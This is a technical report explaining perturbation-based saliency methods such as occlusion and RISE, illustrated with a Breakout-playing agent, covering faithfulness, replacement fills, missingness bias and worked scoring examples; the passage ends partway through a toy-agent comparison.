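# Perturbation-based explanations of agents: occlusion, RISE, Extremal Perturbation and the limits of coarse masks

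## Agents, images and saliency maps: the terms needed

Perturbation-based explanations are methods for finding which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. A researcher hides or alters one part of the input, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The results of repeating this for other parts can be drawn as a heat map. Researchers first developed these methods mainly for image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "goldfish" to a photograph, and later applied them to agents, systems that repeatedly receive an observation and choose an action.

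In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Farama's *Breakout*, the documentation page for a research version of the game, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), right and left. The player has five lives and scores points for destroying bricks. Suppose an agent is playing, and in one frame the ball is falling towards the right, the paddle is too far left to meet it, and the agent chooses "right". The screen has 33,600 pixels (210 × 160). Which of those pixels did the choice depend on?

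The network learned from pixels and score, and nobody pointed out the ball to it. Its choice may well depend on the ball and the paddle, as a person who has played the game would say, but it could equally depend on a gap in the bricks.

### What goes into the agent and what comes out

The observation is what the game program gives the agent at one time step. A single screen is a poor observation for Breakout because it does not show which way the ball is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play from raw pixels. They shrank each screen to an 84 × 84 greyscale image and stacked the last four as the network's input. The ball can therefore appear up to four times in the input, so asking which pixels matter is partly asking which time steps matter.

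After each action the agent receives a reward, here the change in the game score. The return is the sum of all rewards from now until the game ends at step $T$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-point brick that breaks fifty steps from now adds about 0.61 to the present return.

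A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions or action probabilities, and in this report it is always a neural network. The Breakout agent trained in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) outputs one number per action, plus one for how well the game is going. The action numbers are logits, unbounded scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities: $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the logits for doing nothing, firing, moving right and moving left are 0, 0, 1.95 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.10.

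The network of Mnih and colleagues works differently. It has no softmax, and its outputs are Q-values, one per action, all computed in a single run. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it together with two relatives, for an agent that follows a policy $\pi$:

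$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, \pi]$$
$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}[Q^\pi(s,a)]$$
$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return before the next action is chosen. The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average.

Suppose the Q-values of the four actions are 5.0, 5.0, 5.2 and 4.0, and the policy uses the probabilities above. The state value is then 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.7 × 5.2 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 5.04, so "right" has an advantage of 0.16 and "left" has an advantage of −1.04. Nearly all of the 5.2 for "right" reflects how the game is going in general, and only a small part affects the choice between "right" and the other actions. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, complain that people who explain such agents often ignore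 this distinction. If hiding the bricks lowers all four Q-values equally, the Q-value for "right" drops, but the agent still goes right.

Wang and colleagues had a nice demonstration of the difference. Their network computes state value and advantage in separate branches, and they drew a map for each on the driving game Enduro. The map for the state value picked out the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and also the score. The map for the advantage stayed nearly empty until a car was immediately ahead, which is when steering matters. (One wrinkle: if an agent always takes its highest-valued action, the state value equals the largest Q-value and the chosen action's advantage is zero by definition. Wang and colleagues' network subtracts the plain average over actions instead, which made training more stable.)

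The same questions arise for three kinds of system. Atari agents are networks trained to play one game each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an early network trained on one game could not play another well, so a map for the Breakout agent applies only to that network. Video classifiers assign a label to a clip of many frames. They choose no actions, but their input extends over time, as an agent's does. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) studies a kind that starts from a random sequence of movements and refines it over several steps. Such a model has no "probability of right" to track, so the paper measures the distance between the actions before and after a change to the input.

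### Gradients and perturbations

A saliency map scores each region of the input by its importance to a chosen output. That output could be the logit for the action "right", that action's Q-value or the state value, and these can produce different maps from the same frame.

One way to get the scores is to differentiate. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score $S$ that a classifier gives to a class and computed its derivative with respect to every pixel:

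$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} \right|$$

For a colour image, each pixel's score is the largest value across the colour channels. A pixel scores high if a tiny change in its brightness would change the class score a lot. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, so it needs very little computation, but computing it requires access to the network's weights and internal values.

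Perturbation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. If $x$ is the original frame, $x'$ the frame with one region altered and $f$ the chosen output, a simple importance score for the region is $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose the probability of "right" is 0.70 on the original frame, 0.40 with the ball blurred and 0.69 with a brick in the corner blurred. The ball then scores 0.30 and the brick 0.01. The procedure doesn't depend on how the network is built, so it carries over to robots fairly easily. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blacks out or pixelates the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background before the image reaches the policy, then checks whether the robot can still do the task.

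Perturbation takes a lot of computing time. Greydanus and colleagues blur a patch around every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 input, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames for one map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random combinations of regions and uses 4,000 runs per map for one standard classifier and 8,000 for another. That is tolerable for a photograph, but an episode of Breakout can last thousands of frames, and each one needs its own map. Gradient methods look attractive again at that scale. Agrawal and colleagues use a version in which a single backward pass gives relevance scores for the camera images, the words of the instruction and the robot's own state.

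A gradient map measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to the pixels, while a perturbation map measures the effect of removing all or most of an object. Greydanus and colleagues argue that gradient maps are hard to read because the pixel changes they describe need not mean anything physically and tend to lead away from any picture the game could produce. Blurring the ball has a clearer meaning, since it makes the ball's position less certain. The argument is reasonable, but the game could not produce a frame with a black square in it either, and every perturbation method has the problem of choosing what to put in place of the missing pixels.

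Gradients and perturbations can support each other. *See like a Robot* (2026) studied a vision-language-action model that receives a "pointmap", an image whose pixels hold spatial coordinates. The gradient of the predicted action was large on the object the robot had to pick up. Masking the object and the robot reduced success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Masking the same number of pixels elsewhere reduced success less. Moving the same mask to an irrelevant place left success at 51.5%, and scattering the masked pixels left it at 52.5%. Without these two controls, the drop could have come from masking that many pixels anywhere.

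### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the Breakout map highlights the ball and the paddle. It looks right, but it would look just as right if the network had been relying on the bricks.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. For a saliency map, faithfulness means that the output depends on the regions with high scores. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language models, but the distinction applies unchanged to saliency maps. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

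Checking whether an explanation is useful does not help either. In an example they invented, a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

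Heat maps also rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. It fits Breakout poorly, because whether to go right depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle. A map with one number per pixel can mark both objects but cannot express the relation between them.

For reasons like this, Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Nobody has settled how to measure that. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers can only test it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

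### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

The most common proxies for images follow from the definition. If the output depends on the regions that a map ranks highest, removing those regions first should make the output fall quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues measure this with the deletion score. They black out the pixels that the map ranks highest, run the model, and repeat with the next highest until every pixel is black. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the share of pixels removed, and lower is better.

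In a small version, the Breakout frame has five horizontal strips of equal height, which contain the score, the bricks, empty space, the ball and the paddle. Map A ranks the ball strip first and the score strip last, and map B has the reverse order. The probabilities of the action "right" are again invented.

| Share blackened | Map A removes | P(right) | Map B removes | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
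| 0% | – | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| 20% | ball | 0.40 | score | 0.70 |
| 40% | paddle | 0.30 | empty space | 0.70 |
| 60% | bricks | 0.25 | bricks | 0.65 |
| 80% | empty space | 0.25 | paddle | 0.45 |
| 100% | score | 0.25 | ball | 0.25 |

Each step contributes its width, 0.2, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For map A, the first step gives 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.110, and the remaining four give 0.070, 0.055, 0.050 and 0.050, for a deletion score of 0.335. The same calculation gives 0.595 for map B, so map A scores better. Both curves end at 0.25 because the probabilities of the four actions must add up to one even on a black screen, and in this example they are split evenly. A real agent may split them unevenly. With a thousand labels, a classifier's probability for one label can drop much closer to zero, which is one reason not to compare deletion scores across different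 kinds of model.

The insertion score is computed in the opposite direction, by restoring pixels to a degraded image in order of importance and measuring the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. If the starting image were black, map A's insertion curve would be map B's deletion curve reversed, with the same area of 0.595. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred image instead, because sharp-edged patches on a plain background can look like objects. Choices like this affect both scores, sometimes by a lot. For agents, the evaluator must also choose which output to plot. Huber and colleagues run the insertion test twice, once with the Q-value and once with the advantage.

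*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game for classifiers. In the version Petsiuk and colleagues use, a person has drawn a box around the labelled object, and a saliency map scores a hit if its single highest point falls inside the box. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over the object categories.

That makes it largely a test of plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly peaks on the road counts as a miss. In Breakout, somebody would first have to draw a box around what the agent ought to use, most likely the ball, when the question was whether the agent relies on the ball.

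## Occlusion: removing part of an image and choosing what replaces it

A network that labels a photograph "pomeranian" may depend on the dog or on things that tend to surround dogs. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of the photograph with a grey square and ran the network, then repeated this with the square in other positions. This method, called occlusion, is the simplest perturbation method. Most of the others change only one or two parts of it.

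### Sliding a patch across a frame

Occlusion needs a patch size and a stride, which is how far the patch moves between runs. For the 84 × 84 Breakout frame, suppose the patch is 12 pixels wide and the stride is 6.

1. Run the network on the untouched frame and record the chosen output, say a probability of 0.70 for "right".
2. Put the patch in the top left corner, run the network again and subtract the new output from the old one.
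3. Move the patch six pixels to the right and repeat. At the end of the row, go back to the left edge and down six pixels, until the patch has covered the whole frame.
4. Give each pixel the average drop over all the patches that covered it, and draw the result as a heat map.

A negative drop means that hiding the region made "right" more likely, so the region was evidence against the action.

The patch fits in 13 positions across and 13 down, so this map takes 169 altered frames. A stride of one pixel would take 5,329. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes the usual compromise of hiding blocks of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels instead of single pixels. This divides the number of altered frames by the area of the block and makes the map coarser by the same factor. Averaging over overlapping patches also blurs the map. In the Breakout example, about half the patches that cover an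 empty pixel a little to the side of the ball also cover the ball, so if hiding the ball causes a drop of 0.30, the empty pixel scores about 0.15.

For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct label and the most probable label. For the pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions, but it became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and a ball was still in view. An agent's top action is worth recording too, since it matters whether the agent goes left or does nothing when the ball is hidden.

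Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the total activity of one feature map in the top convolutional layer. For a photograph of a car, that activity depended most on some text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. The same grey squares gave two different maps because each map tracked a different quantity. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and doesn't just use their surroundings. The three photographs they use to illustrate this show what the method can reveal, but give little support for a general claim.

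### Three choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, differ only in three choices: how they remove parts of the input, which model output they measure, and how they summarize the results as scores or a selected region. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues tested 80 such combinations, 68 of them new.

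| Method | How it removes pixels | Output it watches | How it condenses the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets them to zero | prediction | removes one patch at a time |
| RISE | sets them to zero | prediction | averages the output over masks that keep the pixel |
| LIME | default colour | prediction | fits a linear model to many masked images |
| Extremal Perturbation | blur | prediction | finds the region of a fixed size that keeps the output highest |
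| FIDO-CA | generated image content | prediction | finds a small region that keeps the output high |

(The table has occlusion setting pixels to zero although Zeiler and Fergus used grey. These are probably the same thing, because their network received each photograph with the average image already subtracted, so a zero meant "average", which is roughly grey.)

All five methods measure the model's prediction, while other methods in the framework measure its loss. Loss is how wrong the prediction is, so calculating it requires a correct answer. An agent in the middle of a game has no correct answer, so the realistic options are action probabilities, Q-values, advantages or the state value.

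### What to put in the hole

Most networks need a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it. Under a strict test from Covert and colleagues, a replacement counts as removal only if the output stays the same whatever the removed pixels had contained. Replacing pixels with black or grey passes this test but can still mislead, because the network receives the replacement as part of the image.

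Breakout shows how this goes wrong, because its background is black. Black is a nearly ideal replacement for the ball, because the result looks much like the screen before a serve. But blackening part of the brick wall creates what looks like a gap. Gaps matter in this game, so the output may change because a gap appeared rather than because bricks were lost. Blackening a real gap changes nothing, so the gap scores zero even if the agent is aiming for it. Covert and colleagues found the same fault in maps of handwritten digits. The empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but those pixels are already zero, so setting them to zero has no effect.

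Other flat colours also have problems. *Hide and Seek* (2026) includes white as a fill for things that are nearly black, and a neutral colour, the average of the ImageNet photographs on which many classifiers train (red 124, green 116, blue 104). The average colour is a reasonable guess at "no information", but a perfectly flat region resembles nothing in a real photograph, and its outline adds edges to the image.

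LIME divides an image into irregular segments called superpixels, hides random sets of them and fits a linear model to the outputs. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight flat fills for the hidden segments, including black, the segment's own average colour, the whole image's average and several averages of neighbouring segments. On a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important segment with any of the eight. Lindl and colleagues say flat fills fail because the fill may be close to the original colour and because the outline of a segment may reveal what was in it.

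Blur avoids the hard outline, and Greydanus and colleagues chose it for their Atari agents. It removes detail but leaves most of the colour. *Hide and Seek* blurs the whole image with a radius parameter of 20 pixels and pastes the blurred version into the hidden region, so some colour from just outside the region also leaks in. Blur fails the strict test of Covert and colleagues, who point out that a large, smooth object such as a mountain survives it. In Breakout, blur would dissolve the ball but leave the rows of bricks as coloured bands. A map made with blur could then understate how much the agent relies on the bricks compared with the ball.

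*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early variant of occlusion that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey. These values are unlikely to match the original colour, but they add fine texture that the network may react to.

The theoretical ideal is to use no single replacement. If $x_S$ is the visible part of the frame, Covert and colleagues define the output for a partly hidden frame as

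$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

One way to remove a region is to fill it with everything that could plausibly be there given the rest of the frame, run the network on each version, and average the outputs, giving more weight to likelier contents. Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only way to remove inputs that is consistent with both the rules of probability and the distribution of real data. Filling the region with the average colour gives the same result only if the regions of an image are independent of one another and the network is linear, and neither condition is close to true for a network that plays Breakout.

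### In-painting: realistic, and sometimes too helpful

An in-painter is a generative model that fills a hole with plausible content. Each filled image provides one sample for the average above. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) was an early paper to use an in-painter to find compact regions that support a label. For an image of a tench, a kind of fish, its map highlighted parts of the surrounding net that were apparently relevant to the classifier and that a competing method missed.

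The argument for in-painting is that the network still receives images like those it was trained on. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes this argument for fields where an implausible image has little value. How well in-painting works depends a lot on the in-painter. Lindl and colleagues measured the distance between a classifier's internal features for real and altered images, where lower is better. Images with flat-coloured segments scored 30.5. An older in-painter, DeepFill, did worse, at 56.5, while a newer one, LaMa, scored 6.7.

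LaMa improved the maps less than it improved the images. Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to the region its map marked as important and checked how well the classifier recognised the crop. On a score where lower is better, LaMa averaged −1.82 in its best setting and flat colour averaged −1.63, over 100 images whose scores varied widely. Rankings of the top segments were slightly less consistent between runs with LaMa than with flat colour, because what LaMa paints in one segment depends on which others are hidden. A map took about 12 seconds with LaMa, compared with 4 for flat colour.

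A good in-painter may put back the evidence that occlusion was meant to remove. In a photograph of rose hips, the segments did not quite reach the edges of the fruit, and LaMa used the leftover rims to paint the rose hips back in. Such a region appears unimportant because the object is still in the image. Lindl and colleagues widened the hidden area by a few pixels to prevent this. In one of their examples, a margin of eight pixels removed the object, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

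A wider margin helps only when the clue lies at the border. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, avoid in-painting. Their method searches for a mask that removes as much of the image as possible without changing the classifier's label. Such a mask could delete what the classifier needs, and a capable in-painter could restore it. They fill the removed parts with noise instead and accept that the images are unrealistic.

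The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose an in-painter receives a Breakout input in which the ball is hidden in one of the four stacked screens. It can infer the ball's position from the other three and redraw it, so the network's output doesn't change. This correctly indicates that the hidden patch held no information that was missing elsewhere, but the network may have been using that patch to locate the ball. A cruder replacement that removes the ball is more useful for finding out what the network's computation depends on, provided the network can handle the altered input. In-painting is also harder to apply to Atari agents, because LaMa was trained on photographs of places and faces, and an agent would need an in-painter trained on its own game.

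### Inputs the network never saw

The most serious doubt about occlusion is whether the network can process the altered image reliably. A frame with a grey square is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. If the output drops, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar square. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) finds the two effects so hard to separate that perturbation-based tests often fail to distinguish established explanation methods from randomly generated maps.

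Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a clear example with brain scans. Their classifier correctly answered "tumor" on a full scan. When they blacked out patches that had nothing to do with the tumour, the answer became "healthy", although the tumour was still in plain view. The errors lean in one direction, and the usual name for this is missingness bias. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues compare the share of inputs that receive each label with and without masking:

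$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of full inputs that receive label $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of masked inputs that do. If half of the full scans and a fifth of the masked scans were labeled "tumor", the bias would be 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 1.6, or about 0.19. It would be zero if masking left the share of each label unchanged.

The damage to explanations can be large. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed classifiers towards unrelated labels and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Single-patch occlusion should suffer less than LIME. Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden, and a 12 × 12 patch covers only 2% of a Breakout frame, whereas LIME and RISE hide many regions at once. A quick test is to move the patch to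 an irrelevant place, as *See like a Robot* did with its masks, and check whether the output still drops.

A more thorough remedy is to train the network on images with missing patches, so that such images are no longer unusual inputs. Sridhar and colleagues retrained their classifiers with each patch hidden half of the time. On the brain scans, this worked better than any alternative they tried, with a remaining bias of 0.00067. However, the map then describes the retrained network, so it doesn't explain the original agent unless that agent was trained this way from the start.

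A surrogate avoids touching the original. It is a second network $F$, trained on masked inputs to reproduce what the original network $f$ outputs on the full ones:

$$\min_F\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathbb{E}_S \left[\, \ell\big(F(X_S), f(X)\big) \right]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and $S$ is a random choice of which parts stay visible. Covert and colleagues prove that, for suitable losses, the best possible surrogate outputs exactly the ideal average described earlier. Real surrogates only approximate it. On census data, explanations from their surrogate were closer on average to the reference explanations than those from the other practical ways of removing inputs, but the surrogate occasionally made large errors.

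Vision transformers process an image as a list of square patches, so a researcher can delete a patch without replacing it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduces the bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked images that transformers still labelled correctly when the hidden patches were dropped, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose plausible but wrong labels. The benefit seems to come from deleting the patches rather than from the transformer architecture alone, since the classifier that Sridhar and colleagues misled with black patches was also a vision transformer. Patches can't be deleted this way in the early Atari networks, which are convolutional and don't process images as lists.

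Sridhar and colleagues' own method leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. They fit a linear transformation of the logits, $Wz + b$, so that predictions on masked inputs match predictions on full ones. For an agent with four actions, the transformation has 20 parameters. In their tests on medical data, the correction often did as well as retraining or better. It can undo a general bias towards predicting "healthy", or towards choosing "fire" in an agent, but it can't restore the network's ability to use the visible part of a frame if the mask has disrupted it.

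### Two patches that matter together

Even with perfect removal, hiding one patch at a time can give badly misleading scores. For example, suppose two toy agents each see a frame with three patches, A, B and C. Each agent goes right with probability 0.70 when it has the evidence it needs and 0.25 when it doesn't. The "either" agent needs at least one of A and B, the "both" agent needs both, and C is irrelevant to each.

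| Hidden | "Either" agent | "Both" agent |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the "either" agent, occlusion gives A, B and C scores of zero, so the map is blank and A and B look as irrelevant as C. For the "both" agent, A and B each score the full 0.45, so the scores add up to 0.90 although the probability can only fall by 0.45 in total.

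Both cases occur in Breakout. The ball's positions in two consecutive screens may be near-substitutes, while the ball and the paddle are useful only together. Substitutes are common in images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When Covert and colleagues removed pixels from handwritten digits one at a time, using a surrogate instead of turning the pixels black, each removal hardly affected the model and the map was mostly noise. The surrogate was a better way to remove pixels, but it made occlusion less informative because it could infer each missing pixel from the rest.

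The opposite procedure starts from a fully hidden frame and reveals each patch on its own. Now A and B score 0.45 each for the "either" agent and zero for the "both" agent. A compromise is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a patch's contribution over every order in which the patches could appear. For the "either" agent, A contributes 0.45 if it appears before B and nothing if it appears after, which averages 0.225. For the "both" agent, A contributes nothing if it appears before B and 0.45 if it appears after, which also averages 0.225. The scores now add up to 0.45 and C still gets zero, but the two agents have identical maps, so we can't tell from a map whether an agent needs one of the patches or both.

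*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses a single combination of patches, the one in which everything else is visible. It adds that the estimate is unbiased if the patch is independent of the rest of the image. The toy agents suggest that independence is not enough. Even if A and B varied independently from frame to frame, occlusion would give 0 or 0.45 where the Shapley value is 0.225, because the error comes from how the agent combines them.

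Hiding A and B at the same time exposes the "either" agent, but this requires choosing the right pair. The 169 patch positions in the Breakout example form 14,196 pairs. Computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating every possible combination of patches, about $7 \times 10^{50}$, so researchers use a random sample instead.

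## RISE: scoring pixels by averaging over random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also tries random combinations of regions, but it averages the results more simply than the Shapley value does. It hides random parts of the image, runs the network on what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel scores high if the output was high, on average, in the runs where that pixel stayed visible.

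In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier detected a cow in a photograph that contained only sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, possibly because the training photographs included few black sheep. A network outputs all its probabilities on every run, so a single set of runs gives a map for every label. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) lists this as an advantage. For the Breakout agent, one set of runs would give maps for all four actions and for the state value.

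### From the definition to a weighted sum

Let $x$ be the image, $f$ the chosen output and $M$ a random mask with a 1 for each pixel it keeps and a 0 for each pixel it hides. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel, written $x \odot M$, sets the hidden pixels to zero. (As with occlusion, zero can mean black or the average colour. Which one depends on whether the masking comes before or after preprocessing, as *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out.) The score of pixel $\lambda$ is the expected output over the masks that keep it:

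$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

An expectation is a sum over all possible masks $m$, each weighted by its probability:

$$S(\lambda) = \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M(\lambda) = 1]$$

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]} \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, P[M = m,\, M(\lambda) = 1]$$

The joint probability inside the sum is $P[M = m]$ if the mask $m$ keeps the pixel and zero if it hides the pixel. Since $m(\lambda)$ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the joint probability is $m(\lambda)\,P[M = m]$:

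$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda) = 1]} \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M = m]$$

Nobody can run every mask, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and averages. It also uses the fact that $P[M(\lambda) = 1]$ is the same as $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$ for a mask of zeros and ones:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

The map is therefore a sum of masks, each multiplied by the output it produced. Suppose each of 4,000 masks keeps a given pixel of the Breakout frame with probability 0.5. If the probability of "right" under one mask is 0.60, that mask adds 0.60 to every pixel it keeps and nothing to the others. If a pixel's total is 1,100, its score is 1,100 / (4,000 × 0.5) = 0.55.

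### Making the masks

The obvious way to draw a mask is to toss a coin for each pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against it. Small changes scattered over individual pixels can act like an adversarial attack and swing the network's confidence for no meaningful reason. There would also be far too many masks to sample from. A 224 × 224 photograph has $2^{50{,}176}$ of them, while a 7 × 7 grid has $2^{49}$, or about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, and a smaller space needs fewer samples for a good estimate. RISE therefore builds each mask from a small grid:

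1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, with each cell equal to 1 with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge it to 256 × 256 by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly into each other. Each cell becomes about 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window, shifted from the corner by a random number of pixels, up to 32 in each direction.

The interpolation avoids sharp edges, and the shift moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask. After step 2 the mask contains fractions, so it dims many pixels. The derivation assumed mask values of zero or one, but the final formula still makes sense as an average that gives more weight to runs in which the pixel was more visible.

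Petsiuk and colleagues used these settings throughout, with 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet50. They chose the numbers empirically, and the defaults have changed little since. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, used 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. On the 84 × 84 Breakout frame, a 7 × 7 grid would have cells 12 pixels wide, the same size as the occlusion patch in the earlier example. Smaller cells would add detail but make the scores noisier for the same number of masks.

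### Results on photographs

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding grey window, LIME and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals because it uses gradients to combine the feature maps of a late layer. The scores below are averages over the ImageNet validation photographs.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
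|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE has the best score in every column, though its lead over LIME in VGG16 deletion is only 0.003, and its own score there had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also used 4,000 or 8,000 model evaluations, compared with 1,000 for LIME and 441 for the sliding window, which was 64 pixels wide and had a stride of 8. Some of RISE's advantage could come from the extra evaluations, or from its mask cells being half as wide as the window, and the comparison can't separate these from the benefit of random combinations.

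More recent tests by other researchers gave similar but more mixed results. The supplement to *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* (2026) compares about a dozen methods on five networks. On ImageNet, RISE had the best insertion score on four of the five. Its deletion score was never the best, though it was within 0.004 of the best on VGG16 and ResNet50.

In the pointing game, RISE was compared with methods that all use a network's internals. With VGG16, it hit the object in 87.3% of cases on the PASCAL VOC photographs, compared with 80.0% for the next best method, and in 50.7% on the more cluttered MSCOCO photographs, compared with 49.6%. With ResNet50, it came third on both, at 88.9% and 55.6%, while the best method reached 90.6% and 58.4%. These results are impressive for a method that uses only inputs and outputs, although the pointing game largely tests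 plausibility.

Petsiuk and colleagues also show failures, including maps in which RISE marks the important features but leaves blotches all over the background. They attribute this partly to the limited sample of masks, and found it especially when the objects in a photograph differed in size.

Part of this noise comes from the random masks alone. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, but the actual number varies. If 2,040 of 4,000 masks keep one pixel and 1,960 keep another, the first scores 4% higher even if the network's output never changes. Dividing by the actual count would remove this part of the noise. A simple check for noise overall is to make the map twice with fresh masks. When *GeoXplain* (2026) did this for weather-forecasting networks, the average correlation between the two maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered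 only nine cases. Even at a correlation of 0.68, two maps of the same decision differ visibly.

### The toy agents again

In the earlier toy example, the "either" agent needs patch A or patch B, the "both" agent needs both, and neither agent needs C. For simplicity, assume each agent outputs 1 when the patches it needs are visible and 0 otherwise. With a keep probability of 0.5, the four combinations of A and B being visible or hidden are equally likely, and C is visible half the time in each.

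| Visible | "Either" agent | "Both" agent |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

A's score is the average over the two rows in which A is visible, which is 1 for the "either" agent and 0.5 for the "both" agent. B has the same scores by symmetry. C can be visible in any of the four rows, so its score is the average over all four, which is 0.75 for the "either" agent and 0.25 for the "both" agent.

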